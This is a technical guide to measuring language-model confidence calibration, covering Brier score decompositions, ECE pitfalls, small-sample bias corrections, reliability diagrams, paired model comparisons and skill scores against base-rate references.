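Model A gets its perfect ECE the way climatology does, by always giving the base rate. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) calls this pattern "bucket collapse", because all the answers end up in one bin.

Foster and Hart cite a 1998 result by Foster and Vohra that a forecaster who knows no meteorology can follow a procedure that guarantees calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does. Good calibration alone is therefore weak evidence of expertise, and Foster and Hart recommend testing experts with the Brier score instead. They still consider calibration useful, and it does help users, because someone who sees Model A's constant 60% at least learns that four in ten of its answers are wrong.

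The problem also occurs inside bins. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) studied agents that estimate their chance of eventual success at each step of a task. They call the version of ECE for these agents "resolution-blind". The error is zero if the estimates are right on average within every bin, however poorly they separate successes from failures there.

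Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, found no calibration results in the technical reports for nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They want every benchmark result to come with a calibration score. That would be an improvement, but they point out that if the score were ECE alone, a developer could get a good one by training the model to state its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Developers could compute the Brier score and its three terms from the same data as ECE, which are a confidence and a verdict for each answer.

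### What recalibration can fix

Recalibration lowered Model B's Brier score from 0.19 to 0.1775, a drop equal to its REL. It can't improve Model A's score, because Model A's REL is already zero. Zhu and Ebert state that forecasters can always correct the reliability term statistically, but that the same correction cannot improve resolution. Model B would need new information about its answers to get below 0.1775.

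Siegert shows that each term is either a Brier score or a difference between two. UNC, 0.24 in the example, is the score from always forecasting the base rate. RES is how much the recalibrated forecasts improve on that score (0.24 − 0.1775 = 0.0625). REL is how much worse the original forecasts score than the recalibrated ones (0.19 − 0.1775 = 0.0125).

The recalibrated score of 0.1775 relies on hindsight, because nobody knows that the 90% answers are 85% right until someone has graded them. With few answers in each group, chance also makes both REL and RES look too large. Foster and Hart prove that a forecaster can get the same improvement in the long run without hindsight, by replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on previous days that had the same forecast. For a language model, this would mean keeping a running count of how often its 90% answers have been right and showing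 users that figure. A benchmark provides the steady supply of graded answers this requires, but most deployed chatbots don't have one.

### Verbal confidence against agreement among samples

Ghosh and colleagues provide the clearest case of a language model signal with a good ECE and poor resolution. They registered their hypotheses and pass marks before the study, then tested five Qwen2.5 models on six sets of 500 questions each. Three sets tested factual recall: one on well-known subjects, one on obscure subjects, and the difficult SimpleQA. The other three tested mathematics at different levels.

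The researchers measured the model's confidence on each question in three ways. They asked the model to state it, measured how much ten sampled answers agreed, and trained a probe on the model's activations from before it began to answer.

They asked for verbal confidence in three formats, to see whether the results would match. One was a percentage, another was a choice of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and the third was the bet in which a wrong answer costs two points. The researchers had set a rank correlation of 0.60 as the minimum for treating the formats as measures of the same thing. The actual correlations were far lower:

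| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Percentage and label | 0.13 |
| Percentage and bet | −0.07 |
| Label and bet | 0.25 |

The figures for percentages are low partly because the models gave 90 or more almost every time, which leaves little variation to correlate. That doesn't explain the weak match between labels and bets.

The researchers predicted that agreement would be the best calibrated of the three signals, followed by the probe and then verbal confidence, but this prediction failed. Across all usable test questions, the ECE was 0.043 for agreement, 0.037 for the probe and 0.036 for verbal confidence, and these differences were too small to rank the signals. Each signal's ECE came from a different set of questions, so the researchers also compared the signals on the 842 questions that had all three. The models got 28% of these right, so UNC was 0.202.

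| Source of confidence | ECE (10 bins) | REL | RES | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence | 0.0326 | 0.0017 | 0.0316 | 0.1713 |
| Probe | 0.0338 | 0.0022 | 0.0515 | 0.1524 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.0680 | 0.0081 | 0.0637 | 0.1465 |

Agreement has about twice the ECE of verbal confidence and about twice the resolution. Its REL is worse by 0.0064, but its RES is better by 0.0321, about five times as much, which is why agreement has the best Brier score. It also costs about ten times as much to run.

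The verbal scores in this table come from the five labels, which the researchers converted to fixed probabilities and then recalibrated separately for each combination of model and question set. Without recalibration, the ECE would probably have been much higher. For example, stated confidence of 90% or more on questions with 28% accuracy would give an ECE above 0.6. The low ECE therefore reflects recalibration, which pulls a weak signal towards the base rate, and doesn't show that these models can state well-calibrated confidence. In nine of the ten combinations that supplied the 842 questions, the recalibrated verbal confidence never rose above 50%.

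Recalibrating each combination separately also affects RES. A signal that only reflected the average difficulty of each question set would still have some resolution on the pooled questions, because some sets are harder than others. Ghosh and colleagues found that recalibration raised the pooled correlation between verbal confidence and the probe from 0.09 to 0.83, and they attributed most of the rise to differences in difficulty. If these differences add a similar amount to each signal's resolution, agreement is more than twice as good as verbal confidence at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones within a question set.

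The recalibration also distorted a test of how the signals disagree. Using 50% as the dividing line, the researchers counted 86 questions with low verbal confidence but high agreement, and only 9 with the reverse. They attribute most of this imbalance to the dividing line rather than to underconfidence, because recalibrated verbal confidence rarely exceeded 50%. They also predicted that such disagreements would depend on features of the question, consistently across models and question sets, but this prediction failed.

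The researchers had two other hypotheses about the models. To test the first, they wanted to compare a seven-billion-parameter model before and after chat training, but they dropped the comparison because the version without chat training used essentially only two of the five labels. To test the second, they trained probes at different depths to predict whether the ten sampled answers would disagree. The probes began to work, on average, about 7% of the way through the network for factual questions, compared with 28% for mathematics.

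Those averages come from a follow-up with finer measurements, run after the registered test gave only marginal support. In nine of the eleven factual cases, a classifier that saw only the question's words did at least as well as the probe did at the depth where the probe began to work. The early signal may therefore reflect which questions look hard rather than anything the model has computed about its own knowledge.

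The 842 questions come from only ten of the thirty combinations of model and question set, so the exact ratio between agreement and verbal confidence may differ for other models or questions.

### A probe with better calibration and better resolution

A better ECE can also come with better resolution. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* compares the verbal confidence of two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, with a probe that reads their activations between the end of the reasoning and the start of the answer. The researchers trained the probe on about 10,000 answers to TriviaQA questions and tested it on four sets of factual questions, three of which it had not seen in training. Each set had 1,000 questions, with ten attempts at each. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

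| Questions (accuracy) | Source | REL | RES | UNC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (73%) | Verbal | 0.052 | 0.059 | 0.194 | 0.184 |
| | Probe | 0.001 | 0.116 | 0.197 | 0.081 |
| EntityQuestions (27%) | Verbal | 0.297 | 0.040 | 0.207 | 0.455 |
| | Probe | 0.000 | 0.098 | 0.196 | 0.097 |
| NQ-open (44%) | Verbal | 0.207 | 0.023 | 0.249 | 0.416 |
| | Probe | 0.009 | 0.077 | 0.246 | 0.177 |
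| SimpleQA (7%) | Verbal | 0.480 | 0.001 | 0.067 | 0.532 |
| | Probe | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.061 | 0.076 |

Verbal confidence has a high REL because the model is overconfident, and its RES is lower than the probe's on every set. On TriviaQA, the probe's advantage comes mostly from RES. On the other three sets it comes mostly from REL, because the model stays confident as its accuracy falls.

On SimpleQA, both methods do worse than giving the base rate of about 7% for every answer, which would have had a Brier score of 0.061. The probe's score of 0.076 is much better than the other method's 0.532, but its REL is still larger than its RES.

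For verbal confidence, the terms add up to slightly more than the actual Brier score, with a gap of 0.017 for NQ-open. The researchers sorted the answers into ten bins, and the identity is exact only if all the answers in a bin have the same stated probability. The sum is too high when answers with higher stated probabilities within a bin are more accurate. The rows also cover slightly different answers, because the researchers could extract a verbal confidence for only 72% of the NQ-open attempts.

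The study then recalibrated verbal confidence with isotonic regression, which fits a curve from stated confidence to accuracy without reversing the order of any two values. On TriviaQA, where the curve was fitted, Qwen's ECE fell from 0.178 to 0.013 and its Brier score from 0.184 to 0.128, while its AUROC stayed at 0.825. The same curve worked poorly on the other three sets, because Qwen gets most TriviaQA questions right and most of the others wrong. On those sets, its ECE averaged 0.274 and its Brier score averaged 0.236, which is worse than the average of about 0.17 it would get by giving each set's base rate as its confidence.

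Retraining worked better. The researchers had the model answer training questions, replaced the confidence in each response with the probe's score, and trained the base version of the same model on the edited responses. In one example, the model had wrongly named York, with 85% confidence, as the first British city to be European City of Culture. The edited response kept that answer but lowered the confidence to 66%.

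| Method (Qwen3-14B) | TriviaQA: ECE | AUROC | Brier | Other three sets: ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original verbal confidence | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.184 | 0.542 | 0.715 | 0.468 |
| Isotonic recalibration | 0.013 | 0.825 | 0.128 | 0.274 | 0.714 | 0.236 |
| Trained on probe scores | 0.024 | 0.928 | 0.092 | 0.113 | 0.783 | 0.147 |
| Trained on probe scores averaged by question | 0.012 | 0.930 | 0.090 | 0.099 | 0.785 | 0.141 |
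| ConfTuner | 0.048 | 0.913 | 0.100 | 0.125 | 0.815 | 0.136 |

On TriviaQA, recalibration has a lower ECE than training on the probe's score for each response (0.013 against 0.024), but its Brier score is clearly worse because only the training improved the separation of right answers from wrong ones. The benefit of training came from the edits to the confidence in the responses, since a model trained on the same responses with their original confidence had an ECE of 0.522 on the other three sets.

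The last two rows again reverse the usual ranking. ConfTuner is an earlier method that trains the final confidence value directly with a Brier loss. It has a worse ECE on the unfamiliar sets than the question-averaged version, but a better Brier score and AUROC.

Much of the probe's resolution comes from separating questions the model can answer from those it can't. When the researchers compared only right and wrong attempts at the same question, the probe's AUROC was 0.65 for Qwen and 0.64 for Ministral. Using the probe to pick the highest-scoring of 32 attempts at each TriviaQA question gave Qwen an accuracy of 77.8%, only slightly above the 77.1% from a majority vote, even though at least one attempt was right for 87.9% of the questions.

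The probe also misses errors that a model makes consistently. In a multiple-choice test, when a model gave the same wrong answer regardless of the order of the options, the probe's confidence was still 0.67.

### Resolution and AUROC

RES and AUROC both measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, but RES doesn't depend on whether the more confident answers are right more often. Suppose Model C is Model B with its percentages swapped, giving 50% for the 500 answers that are 85% right and 90% for the 500 that are 35% right. The group accuracies are the same, so RES is still 0.0625. But REL rises to 0.2125 and the Brier score to 0.39, while AUROC falls from 0.76 to 0.24. A user who checked Model C's 500 less confident answers would find only 75 of its 400 errors.

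*Forecast verification* defines resolution so that forecasts can have it "even if the forecasts are wrong". This makes sense because Model C's percentages contain as much information as Model B's, and anyone who knew they were backwards could recalibrate them and get the same 0.1775. But a user who takes them at face value is worse off than with Model A.

Such a complete reversal is unlikely in practice. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, even the weakest verbal confidence, Ministral's on SimpleQA, had an AUROC of 0.53. A partial reversal is easier to imagine. A model's 95% answers might be right less often than its 85% answers, and that difference would improve the model's RES.

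Another way of splitting the Brier score, which the psychologist J. Frank Yates published in 1982, does show direction. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, gives it as

BS = Var(p) + Var(y) − 2 Cov(p, y) + (p̄ − ȳ)²

where p is the stated probability, y is the outcome, and the bars mark averages. The covariance is positive if higher confidence goes with right answers. It is 0.05 for Model B and −0.05 for Model C. The other three terms are identical for the two models, so the covariance accounts for the entire difference between 0.19 and 0.39.

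Covariance also depends on how widely the forecasts vary, so a low value doesn't necessarily mean that events given higher probabilities happened less often. Merkle and Hartman compared four systems in a geopolitical forecasting tournament, using the older version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2. System 1 had the highest resolution, 0.607, but the worst Brier score, 0.353, and the lowest covariance, which was still positive at 0.387. Forecasts that separate the outcomes well but stay too close to the middle could produce the same pattern.

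AUROC is also limited, because it doesn't reflect the size of the percentages or the share of answers that are right. On SimpleQA, Qwen's probe has an AUROC of 0.70 but a RES of only 0.004, because only 7% of the answers are right, which leaves very little variance in the outcomes to explain.

Whether calibration is more useful than AUROC for deployed systems, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider it to be, depends on the decision. Someone choosing which 50 of 500 answers to check needs a good ranking, and the percentages don't matter. But if the decision is whether to act on a single answer, the percentage needs to be accurate. An evaluator who doesn't know which kind of user the model will have should report all three Brier terms and AUROC, which together would reveal a model like Model C.

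## Estimate the components from a limited test set

An evaluator can compute REL, RES and UNC for any set of graded answers, but usually wants to know how the model would do on similar questions outside the test. With only a few hundred questions, much of the computed REL can be due to chance. REL and RES also depend on how the evaluator groups the answers.

### What binning leaves out

Grouping answers by identical stated probability keeps Murphy's identity exact and is often practical for verbal confidence, because models use few distinct values. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) collected 13,056 probabilities from each model, and the models that wrote them as text used fewer than 100 distinct values. Probes and token probabilities can give a different value for almost every answer, so the evaluator has to group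 the values into bins.

Suppose a bin contains 100 answers. The model was 90% confident in 50 of them and got 40 right, and was 100% confident in the other 50 and got every one right. The Brier score for the bin is 0.085. Calculating the score from only the bin's average confidence (95%) and accuracy (90%) gives (0.95 − 0.90)² + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.0925, because the averages don't show that the more confident answers were right more often.

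Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, add two terms that make up the difference:

BS = REL − RES + UNC + WBV − WBC

WBV = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − p̄ₖ)²

WBC = (2/N) Σ (pᵢ − p̄ₖ)(yᵢ − oₖ)

Here p̄ₖ is the average stated probability in the bin that contains answer i, and oₖ is the bin's accuracy. WBV is the variance of the stated probabilities within bins, and WBC is twice their covariance with the outcomes. In the example, WBV is 0.0025 and WBC is 0.01. Adding WBV to 0.0925 and subtracting WBC gives the correct 0.085.

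Stephenson and colleagues tested this on 4,928 forecasts of sea surface temperature. With few bins, the sum of Murphy's three terms was up to 25% higher than the actual Brier score. They recommend combining the two extra terms with RES into a "generalized resolution", RES − WBV + WBC, which changed much less with the number of bins. The three-term sum is still the Brier score for users who see only the bin averages.

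The position of the bin edges matters too. In *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) got drastically different calibration plots for 92 days of rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger, when they used 9, 10 and 11 bins. Bins with equal numbers of forecasts don't solve the problem, because many identical forecasts can fall on an edge. This is likely with language models, which often give round numbers. With ten bins of equal width, a model's 90% answers may be grouped with its 85% answers or its 95% answers, depending on which edge the software includes in each bin.

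### Why a calibrated model looks miscalibrated

If a perfectly calibrated model gives 80% confidence to each of 20 answers, 16 of them will be right on average, but 14 or 18 would not be surprising. Any departure from 16 increases REL, because REL squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so positive and negative gaps can't cancel.

Let qₖ be the accuracy that group k would have with an unlimited supply of questions, and nₖ the number of answers it has in the test. The expected squared gap is

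E[(pₖ − oₖ)²] = (pₖ − qₖ)² + qₖ(1 − qₖ)/nₖ

REL weights each group by nₖ/N, so nₖ cancels out of the chance part. On average, REL is therefore too high by

(1/N) Σ qₖ(1 − qₖ)

where the sum has one term for each group. If there are ten groups, qₖ(1 − qₖ) averages 0.2 and the test has 200 questions, the excess is 10 × 0.2/200 = 0.01. A perfectly calibrated model would have an expected REL of 0.01 on this test. With 842 questions the excess would be about 0.002, which is as large as the REL values that Ghosh and colleagues reported for verbal confidence and the probe.

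Using more groups increases the excess. Thirty groups instead of ten would raise it from 0.01 to 0.03. Grouping by identical values avoids the binning error but can make this bias worse, because it can produce more groups.

RES is usually too high as well, because chance differences in accuracy between groups count as resolution. Its expected excess is the same sum minus the true uncertainty term, all divided by N. With two equal groups, one 95% right and the other 5% right, the sum is 0.095 and the uncertainty term is 0.25, so the excess is negative and RES is slightly too low on average. *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score* (Ferro and Fricker, 2012) reports that, in general, REL is overestimated, UNC is underestimated, and RES can be either. These biases cancel in the Brier score.

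They also show that no split of the score can be completely unbiased, but they propose one with smaller biases. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, writes out the formulas, which amount to

c = (1/N) Σ oₖ(1 − oₖ) nₖ/(nₖ − 1)

u = ō(1 − ō)/(N − 1)

REL′ = REL − c

RES′ = RES − c + u

UNC′ = UNC + u

The sum for c leaves out groups with only one answer. The correction c estimates the chance part of REL from the observed accuracies.

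Siegert tested the correction on 100 simulated sets of 250 forecasts with six possible values. Without the correction, REL and RES were each about 0.003 too high on average. With it, the average errors were about −0.001 for REL and −0.0003 for RES. But REL had a standard deviation of about 0.012 across simulations, with or without the correction, so a single corrected value could still be far off.

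The correction matters most when REL is small. Siegert also scored ten years of daily forecasts of unusually warm weather in Dresden. The correction cut REL from 0.0009 to 0.0004, so over half of the apparent miscalibration was bias, even with more than 3,600 forecasts. RES fell only from 0.0542 to 0.0537.

### A method without chosen bins

Dimitriadis and colleagues let the data determine the groups. Their method uses isotonic regression, the same technique that *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* used for recalibration, and assumes that accuracy doesn't fall as confidence rises. Here it is applied to 20 answers:

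| Stated probability | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Accuracy after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 70% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 50% |
| 80% | 4 | 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 75% |
| 95% | 4 | 4 | 100% | 100% |

1. Sort the answers by stated probability and find the accuracy at each value.
2. Go up the list until accuracy falls, then pool the two groups on either side of the fall. Here it falls from 75% to 25%, so the 70% and 80% groups become one group with 4 of 8 right.
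3. Compare the pooled group with the one before it. If its accuracy had dropped below 25%, it would have to absorb the 50% group too. Continue until accuracy never falls.
4. Calculate the Brier score three times: with the stated probabilities (0.2285), with the pooled accuracies (0.175), and with the base rate of 60% for every answer (0.24).

Miscalibration is the stated score minus the pooled score, 0.2285 − 0.175 = 0.0535. Discrimination, which replaces RES, is the base-rate score minus the pooled score, 0.24 − 0.175 = 0.065. Siegert expressed REL and RES as the same kind of differences, but used the unpooled accuracies.

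The three methods divide the same Brier score differently:

| Method | Miscalibration | Resolution or discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy's formulas | 0.0785 | 0.0900 | 0.2400 | 0.2285 |
| Ferro and Fricker's correction | 0.0285 | 0.0526 | 0.2526 | 0.2285 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.0535 | 0.0650 | 0.2400 | 0.2285 |

With four answers in each group, the fall from 75% to 25% could easily be chance. With Murphy's formulas, it adds to both miscalibration and resolution, and pooling removes 0.025 from each. The corrected uncertainty term, 0.2526, can't be the true value because the variance of a yes/no outcome can't exceed 0.25. Siegert warns that the correction can produce such impossible values, as well as negative values of REL′ and RES′, and suggests a modified correction that avoids them.

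Isotonic regression never gives negative terms, and its terms always add up to the Brier score. They equal Murphy's terms when accuracy never falls as the stated probability rises. Unlike RES, the method also takes into account whether accuracy rises or falls with the stated probability. For Model C, whose less confident answers were right more often, it would pool all the answers at 60% and give a discrimination of zero.

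Pooling also hides cases where accuracy really does fall as stated probability rises, and *Classifier Calibration* (2021) notes that isotonic regression gives suboptimal results in those cases. The method does not remove the small-sample bias either, because it fits the pooled accuracies to the same answers that it scores. A perfectly calibrated model will therefore still show some miscalibration unless its observed accuracies happen to match its probabilities exactly.

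### Reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots the accuracy of each group against its stated probability. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence and points above it indicate underconfidence. A nearly flat line means accuracy hardly changes with confidence, so resolution is low. The diagram should include a bar chart of the number of answers at each stated probability, because a point based on three answers otherwise looks the same as one based on 300.

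A point above the diagonal has a different interpretation when the evaluator supplies the statements for the model to judge. If a model gives each statement in a set a 20% probability of being true and 35% of them are true, the point is above the diagonal, but the model is too confident that the statements are false. Igoe and colleagues call GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 underconfident because the probabilities these models gave to biological hypotheses were too low overall, which doesn't mean the models were too unsure of their own judgements.

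*Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams* (Bröcker and Smith, 2006) introduced consistency bars, which show how far from the diagonal a point could be by chance. In a simple version, the evaluator assumes that every stated probability is correct and simulates the outcomes many times. A bar around the diagonal then covers the middle 95% of the simulated accuracies for each group.

For 20 answers with 90% confidence, the 95% bar runs from 75% to 100%, so an accuracy of 80% is compatible with perfect calibration. For 200 answers, it runs from about 86% to 94%, so an accuracy of 80% is strong evidence of overconfidence. With ten groups, there is about a 40% chance that at least one point falls outside its 95% bar even if the model is perfectly calibrated.

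Dimitriadis and colleagues also provide confidence bands, which are drawn around the observed accuracies instead of around the diagonal. These bands show the range of true accuracies that would fit the data, which helps more when deciding how far to trust answers a model gives with 90% confidence.

### Repeated attempts at a question

These calculations assume that the answers are independent, which is wrong if the test includes several attempts at each question. A model that doesn't know a fact will often get it wrong on every attempt. Ten attempts at each of 1,000 questions therefore contain less information than single answers to 10,000 different questions would. If m is the number of attempts per question and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts at the same question, the effective number of answers for estimating accuracy is

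N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ten attempts and a correlation of 0.6, 10,000 answers are worth about 1,560 independent ones.

Bootstrapping by question accounts for the fact that repeated attempts at the same question are not independent. The evaluator draws 1,000 questions at random from the test's 1,000, allowing repeats, and includes all ten attempts each time a question comes up. The evaluator repeats this several thousand times, calculates the Brier score each time, and uses the middle 95% of the scores as the margin of error. Igoe and colleagues resample in a similar way. In part of their study, they showed models the same hypotheses with 17 different amounts of evidence, so each model's 13,056 probabilities came from only 768 hypotheses.

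For REL and RES, the middle 95% of the bootstrap values is misleading because resampling adds chance variation to what the test set already has, which usually raises both terms further. It is better to calculate a margin of error around the corrected estimate from the standard deviation of the bootstrap values.

Some questions may have fewer usable attempts than others, for example because the evaluator couldn't extract a confidence from every response. Merkle and Hartman show that Murphy's split still works if each answer has its own weight. Every question counts equally if each answer's weight is one divided by the number of usable attempts at its question, and the weights are then scaled to add up to one.

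### Comparing two models

To compare two models, the evaluator should give both the same questions and, for each question, subtract one model's squared error from the other's, averaging over attempts if there are several. The mean of these differences is the difference in Brier score. Its standard error is s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of the differences and N is the number of questions. The 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error.

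Comparing two models' scores question by question can reveal a difference even when their separate margins of error overlap. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested several models on the outcomes of prediction-market questions. On about 1,500 questions, Claude Opus 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.183 (95% interval 0.173 to 0.193), and the newer Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.192 (0.181 to 0.203). The intervals overlap, but the paired difference of 0.009 was statistically significant, so the newer model was worse on this test. In two other comparisons, with about 1,150 questions each, differences of 0.004 were not significant.

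*Evaluating Probability Forecasts* (Lai, Gross and Shen, 2011) compared rain forecasts made different numbers of days ahead for Queens, New York, over nearly 22 months. Two-day forecasts had a Brier score 0.021 worse than one-day forecasts, with a margin of error of 0.010. Five-day forecasts were 0.010 worse than four-day ones, but the margin of error was 0.011, so the data don't show whether the extra day made a difference.

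Both studies compared forecasts of the same event. The differences vary more when each model is scored on its own answers. Suppose two models give 80% confidence for every answer, and on 20% of the questions one is right and the other wrong. Their squared errors on those questions are 0.04 and 0.64, so the scores differ by 0.60 in either direction, and s is about 0.27 if the models are equally accurate. If both gave 95% confidence, s would be about 0.40, so overconfident models take more questions to compare.

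To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 95% level, a test needs roughly

N = 8s²/d²

questions. The 8 comes from (1.96 + 0.84)², which combines the 95% level with the 80% chance of detection.

| True difference in Brier score | Questions needed if s = 0.2 | Questions needed if s = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 130 | 510 |
| 0.02 | 800 | 3,200 |
| 0.01 | 3,200 | 12,800 |
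| 0.005 | 12,800 | 51,200 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many questions. A pilot test of 100 or 200 questions gives a rough estimate of s. Repeating each question reduces s somewhat by averaging out the randomness in the models' answers, but new questions are still needed because the models' relative performance also varies from question to question.

To compare two models' REL or RES, the evaluator can use the same bootstrap, drawing the same questions for both models in each resample. The models also need comparable groups. If one model uses five confidence values and the other uses 30, chance will usually inflate both terms more for the second model, which could make it look worse calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones even if there is no real difference. Applying the same bins to both models or using the corrected terms reduces this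 problem.

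## Choose a base-rate baseline and compute skill

A paired comparison shows which of two models has the better Brier score, but not whether either model's confidence is useful. To judge that, meteorologists compare the score with a simple reference forecast's score and report the improvement, which they call skill. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, notes that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and the UK Met Office both use skill scores as headline measures. An evaluator can also calculate skill for a language model, but choosing the reference is harder than for rain.

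### The skill score

A skill score is the improvement over the reference, divided by the largest improvement possible. A perfect Brier score is 0, so if BSᵣ is the reference's Brier score, the Brier skill score is

BSS = (BSᵣ − BS) / (BSᵣ − 0) = 1 − BS/BSᵣ

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and a forecast with the same squared error as the reference has a skill of 0. A skill of 0.25 means the forecast has a quarter less squared error than the reference, and a negative skill means it has more.

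If the reference always gives the base rate of the test itself, its Brier score is UNC. Murphy's identity then gives

BSS = 1 − (REL − RES + UNC)/UNC = (RES − REL)/UNC

Skill is therefore positive only if resolution is larger than the reliability term, which is also Siegert's condition for a useful forecast. Model B from the earlier example, which was right 60% of the time and stated confidences of either 90% or 50%, has a skill of (0.0625 − 0.0125)/0.24 = 0.21. If the answers are binned, computing 1 − BS/UNC from the actual Brier score is safer, because the three terms may not add up exactly to the Brier score.

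*Assessment and added value estimation of an ensemble approach* (Ben Bouallègue, 2015) also calculates potential skill, RES/UNC, which is the skill a forecast would have after perfect recalibration. Model B's potential skill is 0.26, so miscalibration lowers its skill by 0.05. Model C, whose percentages were the wrong way round, has the same potential skill but an actual skill of −0.63.

Ghosh and colleagues compared three sources of confidence on 842 questions. UNC, the Brier score from always forecasting 28%, was 0.202. Verbal confidence scored 0.1713, the probe 0.1524 and agreement among samples 0.1465, for skills of about 0.15, 0.25 and 0.28. Even the best of the three reduces the Brier score of the constant forecast by little more than a quarter.

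*FutureSim* (2026), a forecasting benchmark for AI agents, uses the name "Brier skill score" for a different formula. It subtracts the squared errors for all the listed outcomes from 1, without dividing by a reference. In its worked example, an agent that gives the eventual Super Bowl winner 55% and two other teams 25% and 10% scores 0.725. This score can't be compared with the skill scores given here.

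### What to compare the model with

These are Model B's skills against four possible references. The 70% and the last reference's score are made up for the example.

| Reference | Reference's Brier score | Model B's skill |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing among four options and always saying 25% | 0.1875 | −0.01 |
| Model B's accuracy on this test (60%) | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Model B's accuracy on earlier questions (70%) | 0.25 | 0.24 |
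| A predictor that sees only the question | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The 0.1875 for random guessing is 0.25 × 0.75, the variance of outcomes for a guesser who is right 25% of the time. Against this reference, a model that is right 90% of the time and always says 90% has a skill of 0.52, from accuracy alone. A model that is right 60% of the time and always says 60% has a skill of −0.28, because its outcomes are harder to predict than those of a guesser who is usually wrong. Beating the reference therefore shows only that a model's accuracy and confidence together do better than random guessing with a stated confidence of 25%. The reference doesn't work for open questions, because someone who guesses a name at random and says 0% will have a nearly perfect Brier score.

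The model's accuracy on the test is the most convenient reference, since it requires no other data. A model beats this reference only if its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well enough to outweigh any miscalibration. The reference has a small advantage because the evaluator knows this accuracy only after the test. With N independent questions, a model that always states its true long-run accuracy has an expected skill of about −1/N, or −0.005 on 200 questions.

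Accuracy on earlier questions is closer to climatology as weather forecasters use it, because it is available before the test. If b is the earlier accuracy and a is the accuracy on the test, the reference's Brier score is

BSᵣ = (b − a)² + a(1 − a)

Beating this baseline shows that the model's confidence is more useful than a fixed label, such as "70% of answers are correct", attached to every answer. The earlier questions have to resemble the new ones, though. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Qwen3-14B got 73% of TriviaQA questions right but only 7% of SimpleQA questions. The probe's Brier score on SimpleQA was 0.076. Always giving the model's SimpleQA accuracy would have scored 0.061, so the probe's skill against that reference is −0.25. Always giving its TriviaQA accuracy of 73% would have scored 0.50, so the probe's skill against that reference is 0.85. The forecasts and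 outcomes are the same in both cases, so a skill score means little unless the evaluator states the reference.

A question-only baseline predicts from the question's text or topic whether the model will be right, without access to the answer or the model's internal state. The simplest kind uses the model's past accuracy on each topic. A stronger one is a classifier or another language model trained on questions that are not in the test. If a model's confidence doesn't predict correctness better than this baseline, the confidence may reflect only how hard the question looks.

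*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) had Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B predict whether their own and each other's answers to MMLU questions were right. When shown the answers being judged, Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did, which the study attributes to Qwen's greater knowledge. When shown only the questions, neither model had an advantage in predicting its own correctness. Confidence stated after answering might therefore beat a question-only baseline just because the answer contains useful information. To show that a model has special information about its own correctness, an evaluator would also have to compare its predictions with those of another model shown the same answers.

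### Each model has its own base rate

Meteorologists who forecast rain for the same city on the same days share a reference because they all face the same weather, so ranking them by skill gives the same order as ranking them by Brier score. If language models answer the same questions but each is scored against its own accuracy, they don't share a reference, and the two rankings can differ.

Suppose Model D is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence. Its Brier score and UNC are both 0.09, so its skill is 0. Model B has a much worse Brier score, 0.19, but a skill of 0.21. Model D has the better Brier score because it makes fewer mistakes, but Model B has more skill because its confidence helps to identify its mistakes.

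Most users would still be better off with Model D. Out of 1,000 answers, it gets 100 wrong and Model B gets 400 wrong. If a user checks 500 answers and corrects every error in them, checking Model B's 500 less confident answers leaves 75 errors, while checking 500 of Model D's answers at random leaves about 50.

Skill should therefore always appear next to accuracy. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that differences in accuracy also confound comparisons of ECE and Brier scores between models, and argues for comparisons that control for accuracy. The problem doesn't arise when every model judges the same statements. For example, UNC was 0.25 for every model on the balanced test set that Igoe and colleagues used.

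A reference based on the model's own answers also changes if the model answers differently, which leaves some room for gaming.

### When almost every answer is right

As accuracy approaches 100%, UNC approaches zero, and small errors in confidence have a large effect on skill. Here a model always states a confidence nine percentage points below its accuracy:

| Accuracy | Stated confidence | UNC | Skill |
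|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 51% | 0.24 | −0.03 |
| 90% | 81% | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.0099 | −0.82 |

The Brier score is 0.0081 worse than the reference in every row. This kind of underconfidence is realistic. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that models were most overconfident on hard tests and substantially underconfident on easy ones. A very negative skill on an easy test may therefore come from a model that is nearly always right but slightly underconfident.

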